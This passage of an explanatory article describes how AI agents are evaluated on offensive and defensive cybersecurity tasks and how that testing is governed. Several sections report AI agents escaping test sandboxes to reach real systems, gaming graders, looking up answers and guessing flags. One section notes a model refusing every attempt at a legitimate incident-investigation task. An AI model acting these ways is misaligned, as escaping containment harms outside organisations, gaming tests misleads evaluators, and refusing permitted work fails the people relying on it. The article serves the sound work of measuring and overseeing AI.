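# How AI models are tested on defensive cybersecurity work, and how the testing is governed

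## What a cybersecurity test of an AI agent is

A cybersecurity test of an AI agent measures how well an AI model does security work when given the tools. The tester sets up a practice system, such as a copy of a program or a simulated office network, and asks the model to find a flaw, repair one, work out how an intruder got in, or break in. Software or a human expert then checks the result. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and specialist firms and government institutes run their own, because the results affect who may use the model and under what restrictions.

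An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through many steps on its own. A language model by itself only produces text. The tools turn some of that text into actions on a computer, so testing an agent requires more than a list of questions.

### One test from instruction to grade

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent can find and repair a flaw in a small file server that stores documents for a few dozen people and gives each of them their own files on request. The tester plants a mistake in the code so that, in certain cases, the server skips the check on who is asking and hands over someone else's file. The instructions describe what the server does and who should be able to read which files, then ask the agent to audit the code and fix any weakness, without mentioning the mistake. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 auditing and repair tasks built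 on real software projects, works the same way. The agent gets the code and a description of the system and its likely threats, with no hint of what the weakness is, where it is, or how many places it affects.

The model acts on the server only through the harness, the software that passes it instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The harness first sends the model the instruction and a list of available tools. The model replies with text that includes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for example to list the project's files. The harness carries out the request and sends back the list. The model then requests and reads the file that handles downloads, then others, and after a dozen such exchanges finds where the check is missing. It uses an editing tool to add the check and another tool to run the project's own tests. One test fails because the new check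 also locks out the administrator. The model corrects this and finishes with a message that it has repaired the flaw.

The test runs in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting other systems. This one holds a copy of the file server and some invented user accounts. If the agent destroys everything in it, the tester deletes the sandbox and starts a new one.

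An agent earns no marks for its closing message. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes what an agent reports from the state in which it leaves the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader should look for the reservation in the database. For the file server, the grading program starts the repaired version and sends it requests to check that those that used to return a stranger's file now fail, and that ordinary users can still get their own documents. Without the second check, an agent could score full marks by switching the server off. *CWE-bench* applies both checks to every patch.

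A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The transcript of a run records the agent's messages, its tool calls and, if the tester keeps it, its written reasoning. Testers repeat most tasks because the same model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. A run can be quick and cheap. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), an outside company's test of finding and patching bugs, the three leading models in November 2026 took 12 to 19 minutes per test on average, at a cost of $1.34 to $5.11, and scored 78 to 80 percent. As Anthropic points out, such a score measures the model and the harness together, so a score from one harness may not hold with another.

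### Flags and simulated networks

Most tests are quite different from the file server. According to *CWE-bench*, most cybersecurity evaluations of agents measure offence, and the usual format is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text, the flag, in a practice system. Human security students have long trained this way. The format suits automatic grading because the agent either submits the right text or does not, and the tester can let the agent choose its method.

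A capture-the-flag challenge mostly tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines. Testers therefore also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks made for security exercises. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a range that takes 32 steps from first look to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to complete the whole range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. However, the range had no active defenders, and agents weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks to which an attacker already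 has access.

### Why developers test both attack and defence

Defensive tasks include finding and repairing flaws and investigating break-ins. Anthropic also counts secure coding, containing attacks and defensive configuration as defensive tasks in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the technical report that accompanies the model). Offensive tasks include building an exploit (a working attack on a particular flaw) and moving through a network to take data.

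The difficulty is that both kinds of work start with finding a flaw. Someone who notices the missing check in the file server has the information its owner would need to fix it and an intruder would need to read other people's documents. Bhatia, Sivashankar and colleagues designed their benchmark BountyBench around this overlap. It uses 25 real systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485, and has three types of task: detecting a flaw, exploiting it and patching it.

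A developer that tested only the shared first step, finding flaws, would learn too little about risk. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a model must find a flaw in up-to-date open-source software, without clues about the target, and then work towards an attack on it. Anthropic reports that three of its models found flaws at similar rates, with Claude Opus 5 succeeding in 79.4 percent of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 78.7 percent. They differed widely at exploitation, where Opus 5 reached the top grade 4 times, Mythos 5 reached it 13 times and Mythos 5.1 reached it 17 times.

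These differences affect release decisions. Anthropic sorts models into two tiers of offensive risk. Models in the lower tier give useful help with known methods but need people to complete a large operation, while those in the upper tier can run a whole operation on their own and develop new attacks. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier, judged that it was approaching the upper one, and added protections to the public version. That version will help anyone look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, which defenders normally have. It refuses to look for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers tend to work on when they don't have the source code. This is a rule of thumb, and Anthropic acknowledges that some people examine compiled programs for innocent reasons.

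Anthropic now releases one underlying model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial security work can apply for Mythos. This arrangement only makes sense if the developer knows what the model can do in both attack and defence. Offensive scores indicate how much the safeguards have to block, and defensive scores indicate how much approved users could benefit.

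### Why tests run without the product's safeguards

The main safeguard here is the cyber classifier, a filter that detects and blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests or outputs in a released model. Anthropic's classifier has two stages. A small detector screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then examines the flagged conversation and decides whether to block it, taking the detector's result into account.

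With this filter running, a capability test mostly measures the filter. For example, when the classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, most versions of the product send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier consistently flagged requests in all the cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 scored nearly the same as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic did not report Fable 5.1's results separately. The published figures come from Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, a setup that is also closer to what approved security users receive.

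Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes testing with safeguards off as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. AISI, which developers trust to disable their classifiers, also tests this way to measure the most a model can do. The reasoning seems sound, since safeguards can fail and approved customers work without some of them, so a developer needs to know what the model can do without them. But readers can infer little from these scores about what an ordinary user could get out of the public product, so developers commission separate tests with the filters on. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's filters and, by Anthropic's account, never obtained a complete working exploit from that model alone.

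A model tested with "safeguards off" may still have its safety training, which is part of the model itself and stays in place when the tester removes the classifier. Developers sometimes test a "helpful-only" version that lacks this training as well. In February 2025 Anthropic ran its cyber tests on both the production version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a helpful-only one, to make sure that refusals were not lowering the scores. The models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) still had their safety training and lacked only the classifiers and the usual monitoring for misuse.

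In the released product, a classifier can stop a harmful action even if everything around it is badly configured. When a test removes that filter, the sandbox, the network settings, the wording of the instructions and whoever is monitoring the test have to prevent harm instead. Anthropic acknowledges that testing without the filter is safe only when the test is properly contained, and adds that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it was reporting. Removing the filter adds little risk in the file server task, because the agent can finish its work without leaving the folder. It adds much more when the agent has to break into something, the task is hard, and the agent keeps looking for another way to do it.

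### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They have the earliest access to a model and can choose which version to test. They have a commercial interest in the result.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that designs or runs tests of a model. Anthropic says it uses them because they offer more varied environments than it could build alone and because they provide an independent assessment. The security firm Irregular does this work for several leading developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the usual job as running at least thousands of simulations before a release, on the new model and at least one older model for comparison. This typically has to be done within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to discover that an environment is faulty.

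Evaluators vary in how independent they are of the company whose model they test. The November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covered the model's ability to do AI research, not cybersecurity, but its terms illustrate the general problem. METR (2026) received no payment, worked with API access (a programmer's connection to the model) and some information from Anthropic, the model's developer, and wrote the first draft of the summary. Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR approved it.

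Government institutes test models without taking part in the market. They can have privileges that other outside testers lack, such as AISI's permission to turn classifiers off. AISI, the UK institute, and its American counterpart tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release in February 2025, under what Anthropic describes as voluntary memorandums of understanding. A single release may now involve several testers. For Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic reported five capability evaluations of its own alongside AISI's cyber range results.

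### From 40 challenges to thousands of runs

Anthropic dates its own cybersecurity evaluations to February 2025, when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Cybench, a public collection of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. According to that month's system card, Anthropic ran 34 of the 40, and the model solved 15 at least once. Anthropic also ran 36 other tasks, including three cyber ranges of 25 to 50 machines each, which it had developed or selected with outside experts. The model solved 13 of the 23 easy tasks and 4 of the 13 medium ones, with 5 to 30 attempts at each. Anthropic judged from these results that it didn't need to try the hardest tasks. Irregular has since identified itself as the "expert partners" mentioned in the card, so third-party evaluators were involved from the beginning.

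AISI began in 2023 by asking models questions in a chat window, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges and later to ranges. Anthropic's testing followed the same path. Its *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), written with Pattern Labs (now Irregular), covers tests ranging from standalone challenges to simulations of complex networks. Testers moved to harder tasks each time the previous ones became too easy. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time.

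The number of test runs grew as the tests became harder. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported 410 runs on one exploit-building benchmark and 250 on another, plus a test with about 830 starting points and one with 869 tasks. Even with a single attempt per starting point or task, that is more than 2,300 runs of one model by its developer alone. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed the 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

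In several tests in 2026, AI agents reached real systems. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations in four incidents, all in environments that Irregular had built. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that acted against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation.

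## Choosing defensive tasks and grading them

No single event proves that a system is safe in the way that a captured flag proves that an attack worked. A repair may stop the one attack the tester tries but leave others open, or may stop it by breaking the program. The designer of a defensive test therefore has to create a way to prove success along with the task. *CWE-bench*, which Collinear AI published in November 2026, gives this as one reason offensive tests multiplied so quickly while defensive ones lagged.

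### What the designer has to decide

Many designers take their tasks from flaws found in real software. These are realistic by definition, and the project's developers have already written a fix that can serve as a reference answer. But the fix is public, so it may have been in a model's training data, and the model may reproduce it without investigating anything. Designers can avoid this by injecting a new flaw into a working program, as the tester did with the file server, although the flaw then reflects the designer's idea of a mistake. *CWE-bench* combines the two approaches. Every task starts from an open-source project with a published flaw in its history, the designers add new flaws to it, and the grading program has to reject the old published fix.

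Publishing the tasks lets other people check the grading and rerun the test, but the tasks may then end up in later models' training data. The *CWE-bench* team released 100 of its 250 tasks, with their grading programs, reference repairs and 4,400 transcripts, and kept 150 private. The eleven agents in the study scored much the same on both sets, with an average gap of 2.7 percentage points. That gap will be more useful as a baseline for future models. If one does far better on the public tasks than on the private ones, the public tasks were probably in its training data.

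The designer also decides how much to tell the agent. If the agent is given a description of the flaw or a pointer to the right file, it only has to repair the flaw and doesn't have to search for it. *CWE-bench* lists seven other repair benchmarks for comparison, four of which always give the agent such a hint.

A grading program returns the same verdict on the same patch every time, but it checks only what its author thought of. An AI judge can read an open-ended report, but its mistakes can be harder to trace. *CWE-bench* used AI judges only to improve its grading programs. Panels of judges examined sample patches, and people reviewed the cases where a panel and a program disagreed. Some programs were too strict and failed sound repairs that looked different from the reference, while others accepted incomplete repairs. The team corrected both kinds of error, and the published scores come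 from the programs alone.

### Repairing a flaw without hints

In *CWE-bench*, each agent has one hour per attempt and works in a container that can connect only to the service running its model. If time runs out, the grading program scores whatever repairs the agent has made. If the model's provider blocks a request, for example because of a safety filter, the attempt counts as a failure.

The score for an attempt is

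R = S × F

where S is 1 if the repaired program blocks the designers' attacks on the injected flaws and 0 if it does not, and F is 1 if the program's ordinary functions still work and 0 if they do not. Because the two values multiply, an agent scores only if it passes both checks.

Suppose that the file server skips its ownership check in two places, once when someone downloads a file and once when someone previews it. Four agents might leave it in these states:

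| What the agent does | S | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds the check to downloads only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switches off downloads and previews | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds the check in both places | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If graders checked only that the service still worked (F), an agent that never opened the code would get full marks, and so would one that fixed half the problem. Checking only that attacks failed (S) would give full marks to an agent that switched off the service.

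The formula gives no partial credit. An agent that repairs four of five weak points scores zero, the same as one that does nothing. This is severe, but it fits the owner's situation because an intruder needs only one remaining weak point. S = 1 means that the designers' own attacks failed, but a cleverer attack might still succeed. During its reviews, the team added probes to catch patches that stop one version of an attack but miss its variants.

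The four leading agents scored within three points of each other on single attempts. In the table, pass@1 is the average share of single attempts that succeed, and pass@4 is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in four attempts.

| Agent's model | pass@1 | pass@4 | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
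| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

The last row may matter most to anyone who maintains software on a small budget. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored within ten points of the leader at about 2 percent of the price, which makes it cheap enough to audit a project after every change instead of once a year.

Of the 250 tasks, 20 were not solved by any agent. Results also varied by type of weakness. GPT-6 Astra reached 79.5 percent on cryptography and the handling of secrets, but no agent got past 60 percent on logins and sessions, or on deciding which incoming requests to trust. In those areas the right behaviour depends on what the program is for, which may explain the lower scores, though *CWE-bench* doesn't establish this. The tasks cover 185 types of weakness, about a fifth of the standard public catalogue,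 so the overall score depends partly on which types the designers chose.

### One attempt or four

Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds in 67.1 percent of single attempts. If every attempt at every task had that same chance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in four would be

1 − (1 − 0.671)⁴ = 1 − 0.329⁴ ≈ 0.988

or about 99 percent. The measured figure is 79.2 percent.

The four attempts were separate runs, so the agent did not carry a mistake from one into the next. The calculation is wrong because it treats 67.1 percent as the chance of success on each task, when it is an average over easy and hard ones. Opus 5.5 passed all four attempts on 132 tasks, had mixed results on 66 and failed every time on 52. With an equal chance on every task, it would have passed all four attempts on only about 51 tasks and failed all four on about 3. For most tasks, then, the agent either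 can do the task or cannot, and retrying does not change the result. Retries help on the 66 tasks with mixed results, where it succeeded in slightly more than half of its attempts. Including those, it solved 198 tasks, or 79.2 percent, at least once.

GPT-6 Astra was more consistent and gained less from retries. It passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, more than any other agent, and had mixed results on only 44. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had mixed results on 92, so it overtook GPT-6 Astra on pass@4 despite trailing by 6.6 points on pass@1.

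Pass@4 can mislead someone choosing an agent, because in the benchmark a grading program picks out the good patch from the four. The owner of a real file server with an unknown flaw has no such program and would have to work out which patch to trust. Pass@1 is closer to what the owner gets from running an agent once and accepting the result. Similarly, Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 226 of the 250 tasks, but a team of agents could improve security that way only if it could recognise the right answer when one member found it.

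### What a hint is worth

A second benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), directly measures how much the search adds to the difficulty. It uses 920 flaws that Google's automatic testing service had found in 139 open-source projects. Each flaw makes a program mishandle its memory. When that happens, a standard checking tool stops the program, and the crash gives the grader an automatic signal.

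The agents work on the flaws in two settings. In the easier one, the agent receives an input that crashes the program and a record of the crash, and only has to repair the code. In the harder one, the agent receives only the project and must find a flaw, demonstrate it with an input that causes a crash, and write a patch. The grader then checks that the crash no longer happens and that the developers' own tests still pass.

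Every model did much worse when it wasn't given the crash. With a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 87.1 percent of tasks in the repair setting and 65.9 percent in the full one. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 83.0 to 43.8 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 84.1 to 37.9. The typical project has more than 600,000 lines of code and the typical fix changes seven lines in one file, so it isn't surprising that finding the code to change is the hard part. These three models would have scored nearly the same on a benchmark where the agent is told where to look.

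The $10 spending limit caused some of the fall. Opus 4.6 was the most expensive of the three to run, and without the limit its score in the full setting rose to 62.6 percent. Any ranking of agents on long tasks therefore depends on the budget the tester sets.

In the full setting, agents often found and fixed a different flaw from the intended one. The benchmark rightly counts this as a success, because the other flaw also crashed the program. When Shi and colleagues counted only repairs of the intended flaw, the success rates dropped again, to 22.2 percent for GPT-5.4. The lower rate is the better measure of whether an agent would catch one particular weakness.

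A few patches passed every check but only added a guard where the program crashed, leaving the underlying mistake in place. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend treating an agent's patches as candidates for review.

Because all of these flaws are historical, the team also looked for signs of memorisation by comparing each model's scores on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 19.4 percent on the older flaws and 18.8 percent on the newer ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7 percent to 13.0 percent, which could be due to chance or memorisation. The test found no clear effect of memorisation but did not rule one out.

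### Investigating a break-in

Repair is only part of a defender's job. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do after an intruder has got in. The team, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, set up ten cloud servers, attacked each one over a real network connection and saved a copy of its disk. They chose attacks that resembled those on 372 servers compromised by real intruders.

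The agent gets the disk copy and three sets of findings from a commercial security product: alerts, a scan for known flaws and a check of the server's settings. It has to report how the intruder got in, what they did, which flaws are present and which settings are unsafe, then plan how to fix everything. Between 30 and 40 percent of the intruder's actions set off an alert. The rest left only altered files and settings, so the agent can start from the alerts but has to search the disk unprompted to finish the task.

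No simple program could mark such a report, so security experts broke the ten cases down into 280 checkpoints, each covering one thing that a good investigator would find and deal with. Each checkpoint is worth up to three points for detection, based on whether the agent noticed the problem, gave evidence for it and traced it to its cause. Planning is worth up to two more points, one for a correct remedy and one for a complete one. *SecRespond* is therefore more forgiving than *CWE-bench*, because a correct but incomplete remedy still earns one of the two planning points.

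Three AI models from different developers, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, graded every report, and the team averaged their scores. Any two judges gave the same score on 72 to 75 percent of checkpoints. All three were also among the 23 models under test, but Wang and colleagues found no noticeable favouritism towards a judge's own model family. They also asked a security expert to grade reports on 60 of the checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's scores differed from the AI judges' by 0.15 points on average, and the AI judges were slightly stricter. One expert is limited evidence for the reliability of a whole grading system, though agreement that close is unlikely to be chance.

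Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 72.4 percent, the average of 79.0 for detection and 65.7 for planning. No model fully handled any of the ten servers. Opus 4.7's score covers only nine of them, because the model refused every attempt at the other one, where the intruder had got in through a malicious software package. *CWE-bench* counts refusals as failures. Under that rule, Opus 4.7 would have scored about 65 percent and come seventh, behind its predecessor, Opus 4.6. A company that had just suffered that kind of break-in would probably find the stricter score more useful.

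All 23 models scored higher on detection than on planning. GPT-5.5 had the widest gap, scoring 70.7 percent on detection and 36.0 percent on planning. The agents' remedies were mostly correct but incomplete. They would recommend stopping a malicious program and deleting its file, but fail to recommend replacing the passwords the intruder had stolen, blocking the connection the program had used, or checking that the server still worked after the clean-up. Missed problems also lowered the planning score, since an agent can't plan the removal of something it hasn't found. On average, the models earned 75.4 percent of the detection marks for malicious programs, files and network addresses, but only 58.8 percent for the mechanisms that let an intruder back in after a restart, which seldom cause alerts.

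Part of the planning gap seems to come from agents not knowing what a complete plan looks like. Wang and colleagues gave some agents written routines from a working incident-response team. The routines contained general advice on how to investigate and what a plan should include, but no facts about the ten servers. On one server, GPT-5.4's planning score rose from 26 to 83 percent. But the advice could also narrow a search. GLM-5.1's detection score fell 12 points on one server, perhaps because it stopped when it reached the end of the list.

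These scores describe models from the first half of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so 72.4 percent may no longer be the best an agent can do. GreyNoise, a security company, now publishes an index of 46 models that covers attack forensics and the detection of malicious files and network traffic. Even the older models did far better than the conventional disk scanner that Wang and colleagues ran for comparison, which scored 2.1 percent on finding the intruder's ways back in.

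### Searching logs when nobody has raised an alarm

In threat hunting, an analyst has no alert to follow and searches computers' activity logs to work out whether there is an intruder at all. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests this skill with recordings of 106 real attack procedures. In each run, the agent receives a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log entries and has to submit the exact times of the malicious events.

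None of the five models in the April 2026 study passed. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events in every category of attacker behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them, met that threshold in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models met it in none. Opus 4.6 correctly marked 3.8 percent of the malicious events on average, and no run of any model found them all.

Chona and colleagues describe that pass mark as the minimum for letting an agent work unsupervised. They set the threshold themselves, and an agent that falls well short of it could still save time for a human analyst who checks its findings. A later round covered 11 models and more than 880 runs, and according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, none of the models passed either. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* gives Opus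 4.6 an average score of 46 percent against a pass mark of 50. The earlier 3.8 percent is a share of all malicious events, and the agents in the later round had a briefing on the threat, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the model improved.

The benchmark comes from Simbian, a company that sells AI tools for security teams and whose chief executive is Kumar, so it suits the company if every general-purpose model fails. Simbian told SecurityBrief US that its own product, which surrounds a model with extra software, reaches 95 percent accuracy in customers' systems, but that figure can't be compared with scores from the test. Simbian's commercial interest doesn't make the low scores wrong, and they fit the pattern in *SecRespond*, where agents also did worst at finding what no alert had pointed to. But the models probably scored so low partly because of the benchmark's design,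 and other tests are designed differently. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* leads the model through a fixed sequence of analytical steps. *CTI-REALM*, by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, gives agents written reports about an attacker's methods and asks them to write rules that would detect those methods, which are then tried out on simulated attacks.

### What extra spending buys

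Offensive tests often allow a generous budget, because the tester wants to know the most a model could do for an attacker. A security team, however, has to pay for every search. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared offensive and defensive work at fixed prices. It used 39 capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench for offence and 31 questions for defence, taken from a public contest in which players investigate a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company.

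The researchers used completed runs from four models to work out what each model would have scored with a limit of $0.80 per task. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained by spending more than that, up to the limit of its run.

| Model | Gain on offence | Gain on defence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
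| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that offensive success grows with spending, while defensive success depends more on choosing the right searches. The first two rows support this, but GPT-5.5 shows the opposite pattern. The DeepSeek v4 Pro result is uninformative because its offensive runs had a $0.75 limit, so they could not have gained anything above $0.80. Opus 4.8 already scored 91.3 percent on the defensive questions at the lower limit, which left little room for improvement.

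A direct trial with DeepSeek v4 Flash provides better evidence. Doubling its limit on the defensive questions from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0 to 73.9 percent, while it made nearly 500 more tool calls. Some of its runs also hit a cap on the number of messages, so the trial may understate the benefit of the extra money. Opus 4.8 scored 93.9 percent with 603 tool calls, against 4,450 for DeepSeek v4 Flash at the same limit. An attacker can often try things until one works and the flag confirms it, but an investigator who has searched the wrong records gets no such signal, and more searching in the same place doesn't help.

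The contest is old and its answers are public, which weakens the comparison. With no tools and no access to the logs, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9 percent of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0 percent. A model doesn't need a larger budget to produce an answer it has memorized, so memorization may partly explain why the defensive scores changed little as the budget grew.

### Can offensive tasks measure defence?

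Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) are the strongest advocates of offensive testing. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, they argue that agents change the economics of attacks. A tailored attack used to take months of expert work, so skilled attackers kept to valuable targets and most small systems faced only crude, automated attempts. Agents reduce the cost of each attempt, so an attacker who can try thousands of neglected systems makes a profit even if nearly every attempt fails. The safeguards on commercial models won't prevent this, because an attacker can download an open model and remove its safety training. Defenders therefore need to know which flaws such an attacker would be able to exploit, and they can only find out by having agents try.

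Zhuo and colleagues see offensive benchmarks as tools for defenders and want more of them, covering stages of an attack that existing tests leave out. They would strictly limit offensive agents to isolated, audited cyber ranges, with access that depends on how capable the agents are. Records of the attacks would be used to train separate agents that only detect and repair, and those could be released to everyone. They consider the objection that criminals may not adopt unreliable agents, and reply that criminals have adopted cheap automation before it worked well. The weakest part of the proposal is the isolation, which everything else depends on. A few months after they made the proposal in February 2026, agents in several tests reached real systems.

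*CWE-bench* argues the other side, that a working attack shows an agent found one way in, but not that it could find the others, close them all and keep the program running. If that is right, a model's offensive score can be a misleading guide to its defensive ability, and the results of Kassianik and colleagues support this. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1 percent on the offensive challenges and 81.0 percent on the defensive questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76.2 and 93.9 percent. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on offence because it refused all 117 attempts, but it scored 88.4 percent on defence.

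These positions conflict less than the titles suggest. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders need agents able to attack, but they also ask for better tests of detection and repair. *CWE-bench* objects only to reading an offensive score as a measure of defence, and the evidence favours it on that point. Attack and defence both start with finding flaws, but offensive and defensive scores diverge once the agent has to repair something or reconstruct what an intruder did.

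Whether a defensive agent should have to demonstrate a flaw before repairing it remains in dispute. *CyberGym-E2E* requires the agent to cause a crash, which proves that it has not invented the problem. But this requirement limits the benchmark to flaws that cause crashes, which excludes the file server's missing check, and it makes every agent under test do some of an attacker's work. *CWE-bench* avoids both problems by having its designers write the attacks in advance and the grading program run them, so the agent only has to repair the code. This works because the designers put the flaw there themselves. When an agent reports an unknown flaw in software that people are using, somebody still has to show that it is real.

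## Checking that a score measures the intended skill

A score measures how often an agent satisfied the grader, which can differ from how often it did the work. Suppose an agent passes 60 percent of its attempts to repair the file server. That figure is too high if the agent found the fix online, remembered it from training or got a partial repair past a lenient grader. Refusals, timeouts and tasks that nobody could finish would make it too low. One test can contain both kinds of error, so a plausible score is not evidence that the test measures the intended skill.

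### Passes that the agent did not earn

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, searched the transcripts of its own past tests for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester built it, and solves the task in a way that makes the result invalid. This definition does not depend on the model's intentions.

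In solution contamination, the model gets hold of information that gives away the answer. Some agents working on Cybench, the public set of capture-the-flag challenges, found walkthroughs online and submitted the flags printed there. Blocking the internet does not remove the risk entirely. CAISI also discovered that it had left a flag in a configuration file that agents could read. Solution contamination differs from memorisation because an agent can look up an answer published long after its training ended, so comparing its scores on old and new tasks would not expose the problem.

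Grader gaming occurs when a model satisfies the automatic grader without doing what the task intended. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests the ability to build attacks, the agent must use one specified flaw to cause a visible effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. Some agents overloaded the server instead, and the grader recorded a pass because the server had stopped responding.

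Hamin and Edelman found that cheating produced a successful solution in 0.3 percent of the Cybench transcripts and 4.8 percent of the CVE-Bench ones. People confirmed every case, but the AI tool that searched the transcripts may have missed others, so both figures are lower bounds. They are shares of all runs, including failed ones. If agents had passed a fifth of their CVE-Bench runs, cheating would account for nearly a quarter of those passes.

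The two figures have different causes. The four Cybench cases were all runs by OpenAI models, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. On CVE-Bench, five models from two companies cheated successfully, and several of them found the same loopholes in a few tasks. This points more to badly built tasks, which testers can fix, than to one model's habits.

Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. Every model that CAISI checked on Cybench tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by AISI, the UK institute, defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal by a shortcut. All five models in its analysis did this on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. That rate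 can't be compared with CAISI's 0.3 percent because AISI counts attempts, most of which fail, and a failed attempt does not raise the score. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported.

When a model cheats often, its score depends on how the tester counts the cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR used software tasks rather than security tasks, but security tests have the same problem.

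| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. Counting cheating as failure is the sensible default for a leaderboard because it doesn't reward breaking the rules, but it understates a model's ability if the model could also have solved the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which were the informative ones.

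### The right flag by the wrong route

An agent may do real security work that isn't the work the tester meant to measure. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from flaws in real software. The agent gets a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into a working attack that captures a flag. To pass, it must also have used the flaw it was given, which an AI judge checks by reading the transcript.

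This second check lowers the scores considerably. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but passed only 120 tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and passed 157. In most of the cases where an agent captured the flag but failed the check, it had switched to a more useful flaw it found nearby. Counting these cases gives a better guide to risk, because an intruder can use any flaw that works. But a defender who wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is needs the lower number, which Wang and colleagues use as their main score.

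The judge can be wrong too. The researchers labelled 58 transcripts and compared their labels with the verdicts of two AI judges. The first judge agreed with them on all 58 and the second on 56. In both of its errors, the second judge accepted an attack on the wrong flaw. Both judges checked most runs, and people settled disagreements, but Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests and used only the second judge. If its error rate held there, the score of 157 is about five too high, which would not change the ranking.

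### Refusals, faults and time limits

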